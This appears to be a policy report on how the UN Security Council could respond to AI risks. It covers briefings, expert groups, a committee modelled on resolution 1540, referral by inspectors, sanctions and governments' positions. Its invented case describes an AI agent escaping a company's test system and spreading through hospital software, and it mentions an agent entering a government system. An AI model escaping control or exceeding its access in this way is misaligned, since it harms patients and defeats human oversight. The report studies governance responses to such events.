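Two months later the Council discussed AI again as part of the wider debate on conflict and technology. Guterres called for common minimum requirements for frontier AI, common ways to verify risks, and eventually an international framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He named the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue as the means of building cooperation on these measures.

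Those two bodies can do little about AI on the battlefield, the first danger he described. He said people must keep control of decisions to kill and to use nuclear weapons, and he again asked governments to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. He also warned that AI-generated falsehoods make peace talks harder, because parties that cannot agree on the facts are unlikely to agree on terms. Xinhua's account of the debate mentions no decision.

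### Why debate has changed little in practice

Security Council Report concluded in March 2026 that the Council's general debates on cyber threats had not led it to discuss those threats routinely in its work on particular countries. It also said the Council was falling further behind the pace of technological change.

In October 2019, for example, a large cyberattack hit Georgia's government offices, courts and media. Georgia wrote to the Council in February 2020, and in March members discussed the attack in a closed session under "any other business" but agreed on nothing.

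But the Council held a formal meeting within three days when communication devices exploded across Lebanon in September 2024, and again when Poland reported Russian drones in its airspace a year later. Slow procedure alone therefore cannot explain the delay. In both cases a government asked for the meeting and the event was plainly physical, whereas an intrusion into a company's servers is easier to put off.

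*Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 paper by the Center on International Cooperation, describes five gaps between the Council's awareness of AI and its ability to deal with it.

#### Access to technical expertise

The Council has no regular source of technical advice on AI risks. Each month's president chooses the scientists for a meeting, and they may not be available when members later draft a peacekeeping mandate or a sanctions resolution. Bengio was on the programme in September 2025 and September 2026, invited by a different president each time. The Scientific Panel cannot easily provide regular advice without a formal route to the Council.

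#### AI in the files on individual countries

Council members do not consistently consider AI when they discuss particular conflicts. The cut passage on the Secretary-General's reports would have addressed this directly. Without it, coverage depends on whether a UN official or a member happens to raise the subject. At a briefing on Ukraine in December 2025, for example, the head of a demining organisation described how drones were changing patterns of injury and the help that civilians needed.

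#### Attributing responsibility

With existing mechanisms, it is hard to establish who is responsible for an attack that involves AI, as it already is for cyberattacks. Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States blamed Russian military intelligence for the cyberattack on Georgia, and Russia replied that nobody had provided evidence. Even when investigators identify the attackers, a government that wants to hold another state responsible must show that state's connection to them, such as control, funding or knowing tolerance.

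After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the Council's usual practice of asking which state ordered it would not get very far.

#### Deciding what counts as a threat to peace

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council decides whether a threat to the peace exists. If it finds one, it can impose sanctions or authorize force under Chapter VII. The Center found that members had done little to work out when AI would count as such a threat.

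Other cases suggest that the law could allow the Council to treat an AI system that spread out of control as a threat to peace. In 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security, although no state had caused it. In 2020 it described the COVID-19 pandemic as likely to endanger peace. States have been cautious, however. Security Council Report found that few of their letters complaining of cyberattacks invoke Article 39.

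#### Using AI in the Council's own work

The Council has also fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for mediation, peace operations and monitoring sanctions. In the 2025 debate, Denmark suggested using AI to monitor ceasefires remotely, and Guyana suggested using it to spot early signs of conflict. The closed dialogue of 2 September 2026 was about uses like these. The Center thinks they may be the least contested place to begin, because permanent members that are developing military AI will resist limits on it. However, these uses would do little about dangerous AI systems.

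The Center blames a lack of political will more than a lack of mechanisms. It also argues that the debates have some legal value, because states that keep endorsing human control over weapons help form customary international law. That may happen slowly, but customary law also depends on what states do, so repeated speeches will not count for much if the same governments deploy weapons that choose their own targets.

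### Whether AI is the Council's business

Russia doubts that AI as a general theme falls within the Council's mandate, and it prefers forums where all states have a seat. It has also worried that Council debates could pre-empt negotiations on cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. It has argued that meetings on cyber threats may only produce more unproven accusations until investigators can reliably identify attackers. The Georgian case partly supports this argument.

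Russia objects to the Council taking up AI as a broad subject, but it has been more flexible about technology in a particular conflict. During the meeting on Lebanon, it encouraged the government to use the UN's directory of national contacts for cyber incidents. It also organised a Council debate in 2014 that covered peacekeepers' use of unarmed drones, and it joined the consensus on the 2024 statement.

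Brazil takes a position between Russia's and that of the Council's more active members. It accepts that the Council should be ready to respond to incidents involving AI, but warns against treating it mainly as a security problem. The concern is reasonable, because most uses of AI have nothing to do with war and the 178 UN members without a seat on the Council would have less influence if discussion moved there. Egypt made a related point about cybersecurity in 2024, when it said the Council should not legislate for everyone else.

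Slovenia wants AI risks on the Council's agenda and regular briefings from the Secretary-General. Somalia has called for continuous monitoring and early warning, and Mozambique for regular reports on scientific advances. Other states have suggested more active roles for the Council. Singapore said it could coordinate responses to conflicts that AI makes worse. Morocco raised the possibility of a measure like resolution 1540, which in 2004 required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. Applying such a measure to AI would be a much bigger step, because terrorists and legitimate users such as pharmacists can benefit from the same model.

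Brazil's and Slovenia's approaches differ less than they appear to. Brazil wants the Council to respond to AI incidents, which it can do only if someone reports them. Regular briefings would help, provided they covered only conflicts and serious incidents and left general rules for AI to the General Assembly. France and Sierra Leone have likewise said that the Council's work should complement other UN processes.

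Agreement could still take a long time. The Council first debated small arms as a separate subject in 1999 but did not adopt a resolution on them until 2013. In the meantime it could impose arms embargoes in individual conflicts, because it was easy to recognise rifles and identify which side was receiving them. AI agents are harder to recognise, and the Council would have to know that one was in use before it could act.

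## Ways to connect an AI body to the Security Council

The Security Council can act on a dangerous AI system only if someone tells it what the system has done. None of the main proposals for an AI body explains who would do this. On other subjects, the Council hears briefings, collects reports from states through its committees, and takes up cases that technical bodies refer to it. It can then impose sanctions. For AI, there are so far only briefings and an informal expert group that first met in November 2026.

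| Channel | Legal basis | What reaches the Council | Who decides | What can come out | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Articles 65 and 99 of the Charter, and the Council's rules of procedure | Letters, briefings and expert advice | Often a single member or the Secretary-General | Better-informed members, sometimes a statement | Expert group on protecting civilians, 2009 |
| Committee of the Council | Article 29 | Reports from states on their laws | The Council | A record of gaps, and offers of help | Resolution 1540, 2004 |
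| Referral | The technical body's own treaty | A finding that a state broke its obligations | The technical body's board | A case for the Council to consider | Iran, February 2006 |
| Enforcement | Articles 39 and 41 | Evidence from any source | The Council, subject to the veto | Binding sanctions | Iran, December 2006 |

### Nine votes, with or without a veto

Any Council decision needs nine of the 15 votes. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, permanent members can veto substantive decisions but not procedural ones, which include holding a meeting, setting the agenda and inviting speakers. In December 2014, China and Russia voted against putting North Korea on the agenda and lost by 11 votes to two. In theory, nine of the ten elected members could call a meeting on AI against the wishes of all five permanent members.

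The veto applies to substantive decisions, such as sanctions. Even if all five permanent members support a draft, it needs votes from four elected members, so any seven elected members can block it by abstaining.

Under an exception in Article 27, a Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully under Chapter VI. If an American company's AI system damaged hospitals abroad, the affected governments could argue that the United States was a party and had to abstain. But the Council has rarely enforced this rule, which does not cover sanctions under Chapter VII.

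### Information

#### Briefings and letters

The Council can invite an expert to speak through a simple procedure. At the start of the September 2025 debate, its president proposed inviting the listed speakers under rules 37 and 39 of the Council's provisional rules, and nobody objected, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Rule 39 covers anyone the Council considers competent to inform it. The Council can invite the Scientific Panel's Co-Chairs under the same rule, but they have no right to return when they learn something new.

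The Secretary-General has more independence. Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, he can bring to the Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security, without needing a resolution. He could attach a brief by the Panel. Guterres invoked the article over Gaza on 6 December 2023. Two days later, 13 of the 15 members voted for a draft resolution demanding a ceasefire, but the United States vetoed it. His letter got the Council to meet and vote, and a letter on AI could do little more than that.

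A quieter option is to raise a matter under "any other business" in closed consultations, which generally requires no consensus. Both Council members and UN officials can ask to do this. Security Council Report cites two senior officials who briefed members this way in October 2023 on problems with the UN's withdrawal from Mali. It suggests the same format for cyberattacks on UN missions, or for swarms of AI-guided drones that threaten peacekeepers. The format suits an incident at a private company less well, because the officials would have to explain how the incident relates to peace and security.

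Article 65 of the UN Charter allows the Economic and Social Council to give the Security Council information and obliges it to help on request. The specialised agencies could also contribute this way, because the Economic and Social Council negotiates their agreements with the UN. The World Health Organization's agreement, for example, commits it to supplying information that the Security Council requests. Governments have seldom used Article 65, and it does not fit the Scientific Panel, which the General Assembly created. The Assembly could draw the Security Council's attention to one of the Panel's briefs under Article 11, but it would first have to agree to do so.

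The Panel is not allowed to discuss military AI, so it could brief the Council on an AI agent that escaped from a company, but not on targeting software used in a war already on the Council's agenda.

#### The informal expert group

In March 2026, Security Council Report recommended that Council members set up an informal expert group on technology, peace and security. One or more members could start it without a resolution or the agreement of all 15. According to Global Issues, a new group on this subject first met on 18 November 2026.

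The closest model is the group on protecting civilians, which the United Kingdom started in 2009. It meets mainly before the Council renews the mandate of a peace operation. The UN's humanitarian office and other UN bodies tell members what dangers civilians face and what the Council could do about them. Members do not negotiate there, but they use the information in the negotiations that follow. Security Council Report credits the group with helping to make protecting civilians a more regular part of Council texts.

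On technology, the UN disarmament office could take on the humanitarian office's role. If the Council were about to renew a peace operation's mandate in a country where militias fake ceasefire orders with cloned voices, the group could hear from the mission, a forensic specialist and a phone company. Members could then propose that the mission verify such orders before local commanders act on them. Such meetings would also help the Council choose its subjects. The Stimson Center found that states raised so many different threats in the 2025 debate that the Council would need to narrow its focus.

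Participation in the group is voluntary, and its discussions do not represent the Council's view. A permanent member that doubts that the Council should take up AI can stay away and then reject the group's suggestions when members negotiate a text. Companies do not have to attend either, and the group can inform members only about what its guests choose to tell them.

#### A formal working group

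At the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, Zeng Yi, who later co-led the World Internet Conference programme, suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI. A formal working group would belong to the Council and include all 15 members. The Council's working group on children and armed conflict, set up in 2005, examines UN reports on forces that recruit or attack children and recommends responses.

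A formal group would have a firmer mandate and would not depend on which members were interested. But formal groups work by consensus, so any member could block the group's conclusions. The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* concludes that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated body or agenda item. It recommends adapting existing tools, an approach that the informal group fits.

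### A committee that collects reports from states

Article 29 allows the Council to create subsidiary organs. Such an organ could oversee the measure Morocco suggested, an AI counterpart to resolution 1540.

The Council adopted resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004, under Chapter VII. It requires every state to refuse support to non-state groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw such activity, and to control the relevant materials. States that have never ratified a treaty on these weapons must comply too.

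In the resolution, the Council also asked each state to report within six months on what it had done. A committee of all 15 Council members, with a small team of experts, compares each report with a standard list of obligations and records which laws exist. It then puts states that need help in touch with those that offer it. It does not investigate violations. By April 2006, two years after the resolution, 129 states had reported and 62 had not. More than 180 have now reported.

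An AI version could require states to:

- outlaw the use of AI to make prohibited weapons or attack hospitals and power grids
- make companies protect the weights of frontier AI models against theft
- make companies report thefts and serious incidents to a national authority
- check who rents very large amounts of computing power.

The national reports would show which countries lack such laws, and the committee could pass requests for help to the UN's training network. Together, the reports would map almost every country's needs in AI law, which no UN body now does.

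The main difficulty is deciding what to control, because terrorists and legitimate users can use the same model. Resolution 1540 was also designed for non-state groups that want a weapon. To cover a company that loses control of its own agent, an AI resolution would have to regulate ordinary commercial research, which the permanent members are much less likely to accept. In the 2025 debate, the United States rejected "efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, according to the Stimson Center.

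The Council may have less need for a new committee on terrorism, since it already has the counter-terrorism bodies that grew out of resolution 1373. According to Global Issues, speakers at a September 2026 meeting were expected to focus on militants' growing use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms. The Counter-Terrorism Committee's staff already visit consenting states to assess their laws, and they could add questions about AI without a new body.

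The veto might not apply to a vote creating a committee with very modest powers. Procedural votes are exempt from the veto, and Article 29, which lets the Council create subsidiary bodies, comes under the heading "Procedure" in the Charter. In September 1959 the Council created a subcommittee to make inquiries about fighting in Laos, although the Soviet Union voted against it. The Council's president ruled that the vote was procedural, and the Soviet Union called the decision illegal. Supporters of an AI committee could also argue that the vote was procedural if the committee only gathered information, but not if the resolution imposed duties on states.

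### Referral by a technical body

The Scientific Panel can describe an incident, but it cannot find that a state has broken an obligation, because states have no obligations to it. The IAEA can make such a finding, and Article III.B.4 of its Statute requires it to notify the Security Council when its work raises questions within the Council's competence. Under Article XII.C, inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the violation and must report it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

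#### Iran, 2005 to 2006

In November 2003 the IAEA's Director General reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for many years. The Board criticised Iran but made no formal finding of non-compliance while France, Germany and the United Kingdom negotiated with Tehran. In August 2005 Iran resumed converting uranium into the gas used for enrichment. The case then moved through these stages:

- 24 September 2005: The Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions, but left open when it would report this to the Council.
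- 4 February 2006: The Board voted 27 to three, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Council.
- 29 March 2006: The Council called on Iran to suspend enrichment, in a statement that was not binding.
- 31 July 2006: In resolution 1696, the Council made the demand binding and set a deadline of 31 August.
- 23 December 2006: In resolution 1737, the Council unanimously imposed sanctions.

The Board took 133 days to go from the finding to the referral, and the Council took another 322 days to impose sanctions. Russia and China abstained on the finding in September 2005, but this did not block it because no country has a veto on the Board. Both can veto Council resolutions, so the countries that wanted sanctions had to win them over. This helps explain why the first sanctions were fairly narrow, banning trade in items for enrichment and missiles and freezing the assets of ten organisations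 and 12 people.

A referral does not oblige the Council to act. In February 2003 the IAEA reported North Korea to the Council after the country had expelled inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council did not adopt a resolution on North Korea until July 2006, more than three years later, after the country tested missiles.

#### The chemical weapons organisation

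The OPCW's executive council can take matters of "particular gravity and urgency" directly to the General Assembly and the Security Council. A referral requires a two-thirds majority, which makes it harder than at the IAEA, where a simple majority is enough.

The OPCW and the Security Council have also worked in the opposite order, with the technical body deciding first. On 27 September 2013 the OPCW set a timetable for destroying Syria's chemical weapons. Within hours the Security Council adopted resolution 2118, which made the timetable binding and asked for monthly reports.

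#### What an AI referral would require

An AI body could refer cases to the Security Council only if a treaty gave states obligations that the body could check. Since most frontier AI belongs to companies, the main obligation would be to supervise them. A state might break the treaty by letting a company test agents on a system connected to the internet, or by refusing to show inspectors the records afterwards.

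The inspectors would also need reliable ways to check what a company had done. Bengio told the Council in September 2025 that countries may not trust each other, so agreements on AI must be verifiable. He said researchers were working on verification methods for software and hardware, according to the United Nations. Until these methods are good enough, an AI inspectorate could easily prove that a state had refused access and refer the state to the Council, but it would find it harder to prove that a model was dangerous.

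The treaty should also specify when a case must be referred to the Security Council. The IAEA's Board waited almost two years after the Director General's 2003 report before finding Iran in non-compliance. An AI treaty could require a referral if a state refused inspectors access for, say, 14 days. Governments could still argue about how to respond, but they would have to do so in the Council.

### Sanctions

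The Council can impose sanctions once it has found, under Article 39, that peace is threatened or has been broken. Security Council Report describes this finding as a political judgement more than a legal one. The Council can first investigate under Article 34, which requires only a situation that might cause friction between states. Germany has suggested using Article 34 for conflicts in cyberspace.

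Article 41 then allows measures without armed force, including cutting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which some lawyers read as covering digital networks. For AI, the Council could restrict a country's imports of advanced chips or its access to rented computing power. It could also freeze the assets of individuals and companies.

The Council can sanction people and groups as well as states, and it already keeps a list of those linked to Al-Qaida and the Islamic State, wherever they are. In November 2024 Slovenia suggested listing cybercriminals under suitable sanctions regimes. Guterres told the Council in November 2026 that companies that build AI must also be held accountable, according to Xinhua. Listing a large developer would be drastic, though, because an asset freeze could cut off every hospital and ministry that used its models.

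Sanctions work by changing people's minds, so they would do little about an AI agent that was already running. In an emergency, the Council would do better to order states to disconnect particular servers, keep the records and stop anyone from running more copies of the agent. Each government would still have to carry out the order on its own territory, and some would lack the staff to find the servers.

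### An invented case: hospitals in three countries

In a hypothetical case, a company is testing an AI agent in a country with a permanent seat on the Council. The agent gets out of the test system and spreads through software that hospitals use for patient records and drug orders. Within two days, 90 hospitals in three other countries have lost access to their records. Surgeons cancel operations, and several patients die after receiving the wrong medicine. The agent is running on rented servers in a fifth country. Nobody outside the company knows about the agent, and two of the affected countries, which are neighbours, suspect each other.

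#### The first week

One of the three countries is an elected member of the Council and raises the attacks under "any other business". Its officials also contact their counterparts in the neighbouring country through the UN's directory of national contacts for cyber incidents, which 121 states had joined by January 2026. The Secretary-General sends a letter under Article 99. The informal expert group hears from the World Health Organization and two security firms that the same software has failed in all three countries.

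This already helps, because the neighbours stop blaming each other. But the company has not come forward, and nobody at the meeting can demand its records. Some members may also argue that the Council is the wrong forum. When it discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals in November 2024, China called the issue "highly specialized and technical" and suggested that other forums would suit it better, according to Security Council Report. A brief by the Scientific Panel would help, but the Panel's first brief appeared at least 52 days after the activity it described.

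#### If an AI version of resolution 1540 already existed

The country where the company is based would have had to pass a law years earlier making incident reporting compulsory. With that law in place, the company might have told its government on the second day, and the hospitals could have disconnected the software before more patients died. This is the greatest benefit any of the channels offers in this case.

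The committee would do little during the emergency because it could not investigate. It could check whether the country had reported having such a law, though the report might not show whether anyone enforced it. If the Council adopted the resolution only after the attack and again gave states six months to report, the first reports would come too late for that attack and would at best help with the next incident.

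#### If inspectors could refer the case

On the fifth day, inspectors from an AI treaty organisation ask to see the company's records. If the company's home government agrees, the inspectors can probably trace the agent and tell the affected hospitals how to remove it, and no referral to the Security Council is necessary.

But the government refuses access, citing national security. On day 20 the organisation's board finds the government non-compliant by 20 votes to six, with nine abstentions. If the board then waited as long to refer the case as the IAEA's board did with Iran, it would reach the Council on day 153. If referral were automatic after 14 days of refusal, the case would arrive on day 19. Either way, the referral would prove only that the government had refused access, not where the agent came from.

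#### The vote on sanctions

Members draft a resolution that calls the attacks a threat to the peace. It would order all states to shut down copies of the agent and keep the records. It would also order the company's government to halt the tests and admit inspectors or face sanctions. Twelve members vote in favour and two abstain, but the company's government vetoes the draft.

If the company were in a country without a permanent seat, the same 12 votes could pass the resolution, unless a permanent member vetoed it to protect an ally. The supporters could also drop the paragraph on inspectors and tests. The company's government might then abstain, and the resolution would pass by 12 votes to none, with three abstentions. The fifth country would have to shut down the servers, but the company could go on testing. This would help the hospitals, but it would be a poor result for the future safety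 of AI.

### When vetoes closed a channel

#### The inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria

In August 2015 the Council unanimously set up a joint inquiry with the OPCW to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. By late 2017 the investigators had blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State for two. Russia, Syria's ally, objected to their methods, including their decision not to visit the site of a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the inquiry between 24 October and 17 November 2017, and the inquiry ended.

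The OPCW continued the investigation itself. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let it identify attackers, and in 2020 its new team blamed the Syrian air force for three further attacks. An AI inspectorate's own treaty should give it this power from the start. If it needed the Council's permission to name those responsible, it could lose that permission as soon as it named an ally of a permanent member.

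#### The panel on North Korea

A panel of experts had monitored the sanctions on North Korea since 2009. Its work included digital crime, and its last report covered 58 suspected cyberattacks worth about $3 billion. It was also looking into reports that North Korea was sending arms to Russia. On 28 March 2024, 13 Security Council members voted to renew the panel's mandate, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal. The panel stopped work at the end of April.

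The sanctions remain in force because they have no end date, but the panel needed a new resolution every year. This is a reason to keep the monitors of any AI sanctions in place for as long as the sanctions last. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and the Republic of Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team. It can publish its findings, but it does not speak for the UN, and Russia can more easily dismiss those findings as the work of opponents.

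#### The climate draft of 2021

In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution that would have made climate risks a regular part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. It asked the Secretary-General for a report within two years. Some 113 states co-sponsored the draft and 12 Council members voted for it. Russia vetoed it, India also voted against it and China abstained.

A general resolution on AI would probably face similar opposition, since Russia already doubts that the broad subject belongs in the Council. But an informal expert group on climate, launched in 2020 by Germany and other members, continued after the veto. The Council had also begun to mention climate in decisions on particular conflicts, such as a 2017 resolution on the Lake Chad region. This suggests that members should start with an informal expert group on AI and with decisions on individual conflicts before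 seeking a general resolution.

### Objections to linking AI and the Council

#### The veto protects the countries with the most advanced AI

The United States and China, where the largest AI laboratories are based, can veto Security Council sanctions on their own companies. The Council could therefore punish a start-up in a small country but not those laboratories. Governments without a permanent seat might reasonably refuse to join a treaty whose penalties applied only to them.

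Permanent members sometimes accept limits when they face a shared danger. All five voted for resolution 1540, and the United States and China have reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. A shared danger might persuade those two countries to act against criminals who misuse AI, but it is much less likely to persuade either to let the Council stop a training run at one of its own companies.

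Another way to deal with the veto is to reverse its effect. In resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Council agreed that the old sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, but none could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, though Iran, Russia and China disputed the legality of this. An AI treaty could include a similar rule. But the Iran rule exposed only Iran to sanctions, and permanent members would be slow to accept one that could apply to them.

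Other states can at least embarrass a member that uses its veto. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to debate every veto within ten working days. Nine Council members can also call an emergency session of the Assembly by a procedural vote, as 11 did over Ukraine in February 2022 despite Russia's opposition. In the hospital case, the Assembly could recommend that states shut down the agent, and many probably would even without an order from the Council.

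#### Technical findings would become political

If a brief by the Scientific Panel could lead to sanctions, governments would fight harder over who sat on the Panel, and members might tone down their conclusions. Russia already warns that Council meetings on cyber threats may become exchanges of unproven accusations. The Iran case also supports the objection. In 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had concealed its activities for years, but the Board chose when to call this non-compliance, and diplomacy influenced that choice.

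The best protection is to give each job to a separate body. The Panel would explain the science, inspectors would establish the facts of a case, a board of governments would decide whether a state had broken the treaty, and the Council would decide whether peace was at risk. Politics would remain, but most of it would take place in votes the public could see. The Panel should therefore brief the Council but have no power to refer cases to it. Its reports are useful partly because governments can accept them without fear of punishment.

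#### The Assembly would lose influence

If the Council took up AI, its 15 members could make rules for all 193 UN members, as critics said they had done with resolution 1540.

Security Council Report offers the UN's handling of small arms as a model for cyber threats, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. The General Assembly called a conference on the illegal trade in small arms, and in 2001 governments agreed on a programme to mark and trace the weapons, secure stockpiles and tighten national laws, and promised to help enforce the Council's arms embargoes. The Council applied embargoes to particular conflicts, created expert panels to find supply routes, and in some cases banned violators from travelling or froze their assets.

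The Assembly could use the Global Dialogue to agree on what counts as an AI incident and what a report should contain. The Council could then ask peace operations and sanctions experts to report incidents in that form. States without a Council seat would help write the rules, and the Council would apply them only where peace was at risk. Mexico has pointed to another possible link, citing the International Law Commission as an example of an expert body that can make recommendations directly to the Assembly or the Council.

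In 2005 the Secretary-General reported that the Council and the Assembly still had no structured way of working together even on small arms, and governments did not take up his proposal for a small committee to create one. The model also requires the Assembly's side to produce rules. The Dialogue has agreed on none so far, and it is not allowed to discuss military AI. In November 2026 a push by around 100 countries in Geneva to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons did not succeed, according to Global Issues. If a serious incident happened before governments had agreed on any rules, the Council would have to write its own quickly or leave the matter to the country where the company involved was based.

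## Which governments would accept such a body

Nearly every government has accepted UN bodies that study AI or host talks about it. Far fewer have asked for one that would set standards and check compliance, and the United States rejects that idea. China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, but it is unclear whether China would let inspectors into its own laboratories.

### What the votes and speeches show

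Governments have never voted on an AI body with power over them, so the only evidence is how they treated weaker ones. The General Assembly set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 without a vote. This shows only that no government insisted on a vote, though Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*, a news summary, calls it unanimous endorsement. Some governments may have let the resolution through because it gave them no duties. The United States rejected "global governance of AI" in the Security Council 29 days later.

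The February 2026 vote on the Panel's members is better evidence. 117 governments, or 61% of the UN's membership, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. But the Panel has no power over governments, so an inspectorate would probably get fewer votes.

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) puts the number at 135 leaders, up from three in 2017. These counts measure attention more than support, since a leader who mentions AI may want rules, money or neither.

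### What governments say they want

#### The United States

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has presented the American position to the Council twice. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that in September 2025 he rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later he warned against a "drift toward global governance".

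The United States thinks outside control would slow its companies down, the UN lacks the competence to govern AI, and authoritarian governments could influence the rules. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, took Kratsios's message to be that the UN will not dictate American policy. The concern about control is reasonable for a body that makes safety rules by majority vote, because governments with no frontier companies could impose burdens on a country that has several. The concern is much weaker for a shared list of incidents, which would place little burden on anyone.

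The United States has brought AI to the UN before. It sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, as Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan negotiator, points out in Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). The resolution was non-binding and was adopted in 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

#### China

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council in September 2026 that AI should remain "a shared asset for all humanity". He warned against powers that use their lead in AI to pursue "digital hegemony", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also called for more cooperation on open-source AI and for public oversight of technology companies.

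Supporters of a UN-centred system argue that AI affects every country, so a few rich ones should not write the rules. Such a system also suits China, which has more allies in the General Assembly than in the G7. But China could back a UN body that trains officials and shares open models and still refuse to let foreign evaluators inspect an unreleased model. If it dislikes the UN's choices, it can also turn to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it founded in Shanghai.

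#### Russia

Russia wants each state to choose its own controls on AI. Its deputy ambassador also told the Council that international talks must be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

Deciding by consensus protects states that expect to lose votes, and Russia has often lost them in the General Assembly since it invaded Ukraine. It would also let any one government block a safety standard. If "intergovernmental" meant that only governments could take part, the body would exclude the companies that know the most about frontier models. Russia might accept a forum or a directory of national contacts on these terms, but an international inspectorate would contradict Russia's main point.

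#### France, the European Union and the United Kingdom

France comes closest to asking for a body with real powers. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged governments to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. President Emmanuel Macron has suggested a way to enforce such rules, by making companies' access to markets depend on whether they accept safety principles.

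In September 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and 20 countries asked UN members to explore a new international institution. Germany and Spain signed, but France and the United Kingdom were not on the first list of signatories. France was probably not opposed, since Barrot made his own appeal two days later.

Britain's foreign secretary told the Council that governments must get better at preventing AI accidents, and that people will get the full benefits of AI only with proper regulation. The year before, Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy had called for formal controls on military AI. None of these positions requires a UN inspectorate, and Britain has so far put more effort into its own AI institute and the network of similar institutes.

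#### India

India's position is harder to predict. It hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, where Guterres called for a $3 billion fund, but it was not among the first signatories of either of the autumn's two main declarations on frontier AI. In December 2023 it voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 152 states supported, because it wanted to keep the subject in existing treaty talks. India may therefore be more willing to support a fund than a new body with powers over security, though its vote on weapons may not reflect its views on civilian AI.

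#### Developing countries

Many developing countries want to help set the rules for AI and to have the means to use it. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The claim can't be literally true, because every UN member could take part when the Assembly negotiated its AI resolutions, but it fits the Advisory Body's finding that most countries had been absent from the smaller groups.

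They also have their own security concerns. Liberia's ambassador told the Council that it should not wait for a collapse before preparing a common defence, and that technology affecting war and sovereignty was "squarely within the purview of the Council". He warned against both too much regulation and too little. Pakistan's defence minister said the country's conflict with India in May 2025 was the first in which one nuclear-armed state used autonomous weapons against another.

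Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, has made some of the most specific demands. When asked, she agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wants her government to be able to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". A government could put that in a contract without a UN body, but Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has little bargaining power with a frontier AI company. A standard clause that many governments insisted on would help.

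### What governments and companies are agreeing elsewhere

#### The United States and China

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Their governments had not held one since May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Officials planned to meet before Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side, and Washington also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with Xi, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

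Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that the United States and China also signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a G20 meeting shortly before the talks. So the United States will agree on principles with China when no international body oversees them.

By October the Center on International Cooperation was describing "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". Public accounts give few details of what each side has to report, how quickly or to whom. One proposal from around the time of the talks, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommended regular meetings modelled on a 1998 agreement under which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last when the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful.

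MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, proposed an even more limited exchange of technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, which would require no negotiation. They would leave out export controls and open-source policy, the subjects most likely to cause disagreement.

A deal like this could help a UN body if Washington and Beijing agreed on what counts as an incident and let others use the definition. No other pair of countries could give a definition as much weight. But if the deal replaced a UN body, it would leave out the countries where the damage happens. According to The News International, Australia said it learned only months later that an OpenAI agent had entered a government system. Australia would not have learned sooner from a hotline between Washington and Beijing unless one of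 them chose to pass on the warning.

#### Coalitions of like-minded states

Norway and Finland led the first of the autumn's two declarations, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out in full. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give qualified evaluators enough access, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

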